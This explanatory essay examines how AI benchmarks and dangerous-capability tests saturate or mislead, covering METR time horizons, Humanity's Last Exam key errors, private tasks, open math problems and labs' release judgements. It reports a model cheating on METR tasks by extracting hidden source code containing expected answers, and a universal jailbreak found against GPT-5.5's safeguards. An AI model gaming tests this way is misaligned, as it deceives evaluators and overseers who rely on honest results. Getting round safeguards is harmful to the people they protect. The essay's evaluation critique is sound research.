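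Equal multiples of the time tasks take humans don't represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

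Cheating is another source of error. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on which cheating attempts METR detected and how it counted them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with a collection of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months. But the update extended the scale partly by estimating most of the human completion times instead of measuring them.

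METR also added tasks that a program cannot grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether they could use them. The staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such tasks are much closer to research than fixing a known bug is, but there are few of them, and different judges might set the bar elsewhere.

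Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from METR's scale with data on the work that employees at OpenAI and Google give to models. According to Faisal's account of this analysis, the horizon for real work at an 80 percent success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The METR-based estimates are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived those estimates from a linked scale of the kind Epoch AI publishes, so the conversion could explain part of the gap. METR warns that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. The comparison is therefore a good argument against using METR's chart to forecast when AI will take over whole jobs, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

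### Harder questions: Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is meant to be difficult for models in the way GPQA no longer is. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Scale AI lists prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Only 24 percent of the questions are multiple choice, so answer options can help models much less than on GPQA. About 14 percent require the model to understand an image.

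When the exam launched in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 8.3 percent. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4 percent, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Several generations of stronger models have come out since. Live Science adds that human experts score around 90 percent in their own fields.

That human figure is hard to reconcile with the errors reported in the answer key. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), Skarlinski and colleagues at the research laboratory FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers had experts review such questions and put the figure at about 18 percent. Even at that rate, someone who answered every one of these questions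 correctly would score only about 82 percent on them.

The organisers' selection method probably made such errors more common. They accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and a model that answers correctly will fail any question with a wrong answer key. Suppose 5 percent of the submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models fail all of these but only 20 percent of the sound ones. Of every 100 submissions, 5 faulty and 19 sound questions would pass the filter, so about 21 percent of the exam would be faulty. Expert review can remove some of the faulty questions, but the questions are hard to check for the same reason they are hard to answer. Artificial Analysis had a related problem when it changed its office tasks until a model failed.

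The faulty questions matter more as scores rise. An error rate of 18 percent makes little difference to a comparison between models that score 8 and 20 percent. Once models score above 75 percent, much of the gap between them may come from how often they reproduce the question writers' mistakes.

### Private and renewed tasks

METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. METR (2026) recalculated models' time horizons without the public tasks to see whether those tasks affected the results. Most horizons hardly changed, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent because the model had scored high on RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning research tasks. METR considers those scores legitimate. However, a leak of the public tasks into training data could produce the same pattern, and outsiders can't examine the private tasks to see whether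 they differ from the public ones in some other way.

The tasks are also not completely secret, because whoever runs the model receives them during the test. METR therefore tests downloadable models only through companies that promise not to keep the data. Knowing the subject of a task can be enough to prepare for it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public and that few of the tasks are long. A laboratory that trained its model on similar problems, even inadvertently, could raise the model's time horizon without improving its ability elsewhere.

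Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its tasks. In a fully private test, a similar number of faults could go unnoticed for years, and only the owner could correct them. FrontierCode has this drawback, since nobody outside Cognition can easily check the claims about its grading accuracy. It is also uncertain how much secrecy helps, because Akhtar and colleagues' study included too few private tests to detect a benefit.

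Regularly replacing a test's tasks protects against leaks and allows the old tasks to be published, but it also changes the test. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Its time horizon estimate fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR considers the new collection better overall. It had to rerun old models to compare them with new ones on the same scale, but could do so for only 14 of 33, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

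### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems protect against contamination better than private tests do, because no one has an answer to leak. In November 2026, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a check also removes most of the uncertainty about grading, if the formal statement matches the original problem.

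The models' training data certainly included earlier research on these problems, which any mathematician would also have read, but the models could not have memorised the missing steps. These results are therefore better evidence of original reasoning than any score on GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam.

The protection fails if somebody has already solved the problem. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead retrieved existing solutions from papers that the list's keeper did not know about, which was still useful work.

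A few successes also don't show how often a model succeeds. A laboratory that announces six solved problems may have tried ten or a thousand, which would mean a success rate of 60 or 0.6 percent. People often choose problems that seem suited to the model and may spend months trying different approaches. A fair estimate would require a list of problems fixed in advance and a report on every attempt. Even then, three successes on a list of 20 would give a rate of 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 38 percent. Solved problems also can't be reused to test later models fairly, because their solutions become public.

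Comparing models with people on open math problems is also misleading. Human mathematicians have a success rate of zero on these problems by definition, because a problem is no longer open once someone solves it. A model that solves one in a hundred would beat that rate, yet it might fail on many problems that people solved last year.

Progress on some open problems can be measured in finer steps than solved or unsolved. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes searches for elliptic curves with a high "rank", a measure of how many rational solutions their equations have. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. A record like this can keep rising and is easy to compare over time, but it depends on the people, methods and computing power behind the search as well as the model.

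### Why a passed test cannot rule out danger

Developers use some tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the test covers a necessary part of that work, and the model fails despite good tools and a serious attempt, it probably can't do the whole. Once the model passes, developers can no longer make this argument. The pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because real weapons work involves much more than the test, and developers still don't know how much of the rest the model can do. When every new model passes, they can't use the results to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one.

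Saturation means something different on tests where a high score is the safe result. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 report that recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard test of refusing forbidden requests. That is reassuring about those requests, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety.

The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticised OpenAI for drawing reassuring conclusions from saturated capability tests. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3. It noted that one test was approaching saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged o3 to be close to but below its "high" risk threshold, without explaining which results would have changed that judgment. The essay argues that the scores suggest a dangerous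 ability and certainly don't rule one out.

Tests of models' ability to do AI research had the same problem in 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a testing and safety report released with the model in February, Anthropic stated that the model had saturated most of its automated tests in this area. These tests no longer helped to rule out the level of autonomy that would require stronger safeguards, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

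Employees see a model fail at real work that no test covers, so their judgement is valuable. But they also work for the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders can't check their impressions. The survey also covered only 16 employees. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, up to 17 percent of its staff could have disagreed without any of them appearing in the survey.

### What laboratories relied on instead

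As an outside tester of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit on its abilities. METR instead relied on the trend in earlier models, its own observations of the model's mistakes, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Mythos 5 sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success in open-ended research. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. An argument from trends works well while progress is steady, but it would miss a sudden jump, when a warning would matter most.

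Developers can also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as less capable than its Opus and Mythos models, so it did not advance the company's capability frontier. If a stronger model is safe to release, a weaker one with similar safeguards and behaviour should be too. But this comparison repeats any error in the earlier assessment, and it cannot be used for the strongest model. It is also a better guide to ability than to behaviour. Anthropic rated the risk of Sonnet 5 acting against its developers' intentions as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

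Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that link a model's abilities to required safeguards, in February 2026, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. For the company's most capable models, the new version gives less weight to tests that rule an ability in or out and more to an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can draw on many kinds of evidence, so it is still useful when one test saturates. But outsiders can see when a company has crossed a fixed threshold, while an overall judgement leaves the company more room to reach the conclusion it prefers.

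OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra below "critical", the highest level in its framework, because of a test they still failed. It reported that the models could find security weaknesses and write parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets without human help. This kind of argument is sound if the testers gave the models suitable tools and enough attempts, but it no longer applies once a model succeeds.

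When a developer can no longer show that a model lacks an ability, the case for releasing it depends more on the safeguards that stop people from misusing it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a "universal jailbreak", a way around them that works for many kinds of request. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version. Transformer objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

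Giving outsiders access to a company's internal evidence could replace some of the information that saturated tests no longer provide. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as a roughly twofold increase in the rate of progress, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. He also regrets the extent of the redactions. METR confirmed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, but readers cannot retrace its reasoning. METR also considered much of the hidden evidence open to more than one interpretation.
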